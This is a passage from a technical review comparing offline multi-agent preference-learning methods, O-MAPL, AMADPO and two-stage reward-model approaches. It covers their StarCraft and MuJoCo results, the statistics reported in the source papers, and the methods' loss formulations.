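O-MAPL has the highest win rate in 16 of the 19 battles. IPL with VDN is slightly ahead in Corridor and in the Protoss battle with five units a side, and ties with O-MAPL in a third battle. With GPT-4o's labels, O-MAPL leads in 17 battles, ties in Corridor and loses narrowly in the Zerg battle of 20 against 23.

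The paper describes its StarCraft spreads as standard deviations over four training runs, but they cannot be. If four win rates average 0.6%, their standard deviation is at most 1.2, and the paper gives 3.8. The published spreads are close to what chance alone would produce in groups of four episodes, so they mostly measure luck in individual battles rather than variation between training runs. O-MAPL's consistent lead over many battles is better evidence that it works than any single comparison.

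Most of the lead over the two-stage method remains without the learned mixer. IPL with a plain sum has an average win rate 8 points higher than the two-stage method, and the mixer adds another 2.6. Learning directly from preferences isn't enough by itself, since independent IPL does worse than behaviour cloning. The two-stage method is also a weak baseline. On average it does slightly worse than behaviour cloning, mainly because it loses so many Corridor battles.

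O-MAPL often earns a lower average return than the recordings it learns from. With rule-based labels, this happens in 11 of the 19 battles and for two of the robots. For Hopper, O-MAPL reaches 1,114, while the recordings average 1,354. It clearly succeeds with the half-cheetah, reaching 4,382 against an average of 1,641.

GPT-4o's labels raise O-MAPL's mean win rate to 38.5% and behaviour cloning's from 25.8% to 29.9%, so the benefit is not specific to O-MAPL. A likely reason is that the rule can favour a lost battle because it came from the better dataset, whereas GPT-4o was given the outcome of each battle.

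The published version adds a test with less data, which is relevant to the claim that two-stage methods need many more labels. With a quarter of the pairs, O-MAPL's return for Hopper falls by 44% to 629, and the two-stage method's falls by 31% to 617. For Ant, the returns fall by 15% and 29%, respectively. The results support the claim for Ant but not for Hopper.

### Fitting the policies themselves

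AMADPO, the method of Kou and colleagues, goes further and fits the policies to preferences without any value function. It takes its name and general idea from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains language models on comparisons. Each agent's part in a recording gets a score that measures how much more likely its policy makes the recorded actions than the behaviour policy did:

$$g_i(\tau) = \frac{\alpha}{H} \sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi_i(a_{i,t}\mid z_{i,t})}{\mu_i(a_{i,t}\mid z_{i,t})}.$$

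If the new policy doubles the probability of every action, the score is 0.69α. The policies then minimise

$$-\log \frac{e^{G^+}}{e^{G^+} + \lambda e^{G^-}}, \qquad G^{\pm} = \sum_i \omega_i^{\pm}\, g_i(\tau^{\pm}),$$

where τ⁺ is the preferred recording, τ⁻ is the other one and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. This makes the actions in τ⁺ more likely and those in τ⁻ less likely. The agents' weights ω come from the scoring model that Kou and colleagues first fit to the team and per-agent labels, so AMADPO still has two stages, and errors in the scoring model can reach the policies.

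Rearranging the formula for π\* gives β log(π\*/μ) = Q − V, so AMADPO in effect scores each action by its advantage, whereas O-MAPL scores it by its reward. Without discounting or randomness, the advantages in a recording add up to the total reward plus the value of the last state minus the value of the first. This scoring would favour the cook carrying a finished soup over the idle cook, as most people probably would. But the script in the experiments labels recordings by total reward, so the labels do not follow the model that the loss implies.

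Better agents get larger weights in the preferred recording. Kou and colleagues reverse the weights in the less-preferred recording so that the policies move away mainly from bad play. In the five-unit example, if medium play scores 1 and poor play scores 0, unit 2's medium play in the less-preferred recording would have a weight of 0.32 without the reversal, and the loss would push the unit strongly away from it. The reversal lowers the weight to 0.10.

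The loss still pushes unit 2 away from its better play, though less strongly, and draws it towards its poor play in the preferred recording. No term in the loss pulls a policy towards anything in τ⁻, although Kou and colleagues describe the method as learning from good agents in both recordings. Unit 2 can learn medium play only from other pairs, where that play appears in the preferred recording.

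Reversing the weights improved the average return on all four datasets tested, for example from 6.8 to 9.5 in a battle of 8 against 9. However, the four averages without the reversal also appear, with two of them swapped, as the results of a different test on how to measure distance from a recording. At least one of the two sets is probably a copying error.

AMADPO had a higher return than ICQ with any of four kinds of learned reward on 20 of 24 datasets. It did worse on one of the two datasets with three units a side, both datasets with 10 units against 11, and one with 6 against 8. Kou and colleagues also gave the reward models the per-agent labels, so those labels gave AMADPO no advantage. But some of the two-stage scores are suspiciously low. In one battle with eight units a side, all four reward models lead to a return of 0.17 on low-quality data, where behaviour cloning gets 3.31. ICQ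 imitates recorded actions, so a return this far below behaviour cloning's suggests a fault in training as well as in the rewards.

Later in 2025, *Learning Preferences Without Interaction for Cooperative AI* (Ma, 2025) trained agents in Overcooked to adapt to different styles of preference. The training alternates between learning preferences from recordings and restoring the agent's ability to cooperate more generally, without access to the real environment. The method uses existing reinforcement learning algorithms, so it is an alternative to O-MAPL and AMADPO rather than an extension of either.

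### Direct and two-stage methods compared

| | Two-stage methods | O-MAPL | AMADPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Labels** | Team, per agent or both | Team | Team and per agent |
| **Labels should follow** | Total reward | Total reward | Advantages, weighted by agent |
| **Fitted to the labels** | Reward model | Value functions | Scoring model, then policies |
| **Unlabelled recordings** | Usable for training policies | Not used | Used after automatic labelling |
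| **Open to inspection** | Reward of any step | Values and the implied reward | Agents' scores |
| **Type of game** | Depends on the second stage | Cooperative | Cooperative |

A separate reward model is the easiest to check because, before training any policy, a researcher can test it on held-out labels and look for situations it rates strangely. It can also supply rewards for other recordings or another offline algorithm.

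O-MAPL's implied reward, $Q_{\text{tot}} - \gamma V_{\text{tot}}$, can be computed at any time, but it is reliable only if $V_{\text{tot}}$ is the soft value of $Q_{\text{tot}}$. Bui and colleagues report that the implied totals in the 2-against-64 battle average 9.3 for preferred recordings and −8.4 for the others. This shows that the model has fitted the labels. Labels outside the training data would be needed to show whether it learned what makes a battle go well or only how to recognise recordings from the better dataset. For AMADPO, one can examine which agents the scoring model favours, but it has no separate reward to test.

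In each paper, the direct method usually outperforms two-stage baselines trained on the same data. However, these baselines often do no better than behaviour cloning, so it is hard to tell whether two-stage learning is inferior in principle or just worked badly in these experiments. Neither paper tests the other's method or the pipeline of Zhang and colleagues. Their StarCraft battles overlap, but their scores are not comparable because the recordings and labels differ. A fair test would give every method the same recordings and labels, and include a two-stage baseline that works well with the true rewards.

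Neither direct method can find an equilibrium when the agents' interests conflict, which is the task in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* and in the work of Nika and colleagues. Giving each agent its own Q would not be enough, because the learner would have to settle on an equilibrium before it could infer the rewards. V follows from Q in a cooperative game because the whole team maximises the same quantity, but in a general-sum game the value of a state also depends on which equilibrium the agents will play there. Before the two cooks reach the passage, the next state is worth 2 to cook 1 if cook 1 will go first and 1 if cook 2 will. If cook 1's current action has a Q-value of 2, the inverse Bellman relation without discounting gives that action a reward of 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.
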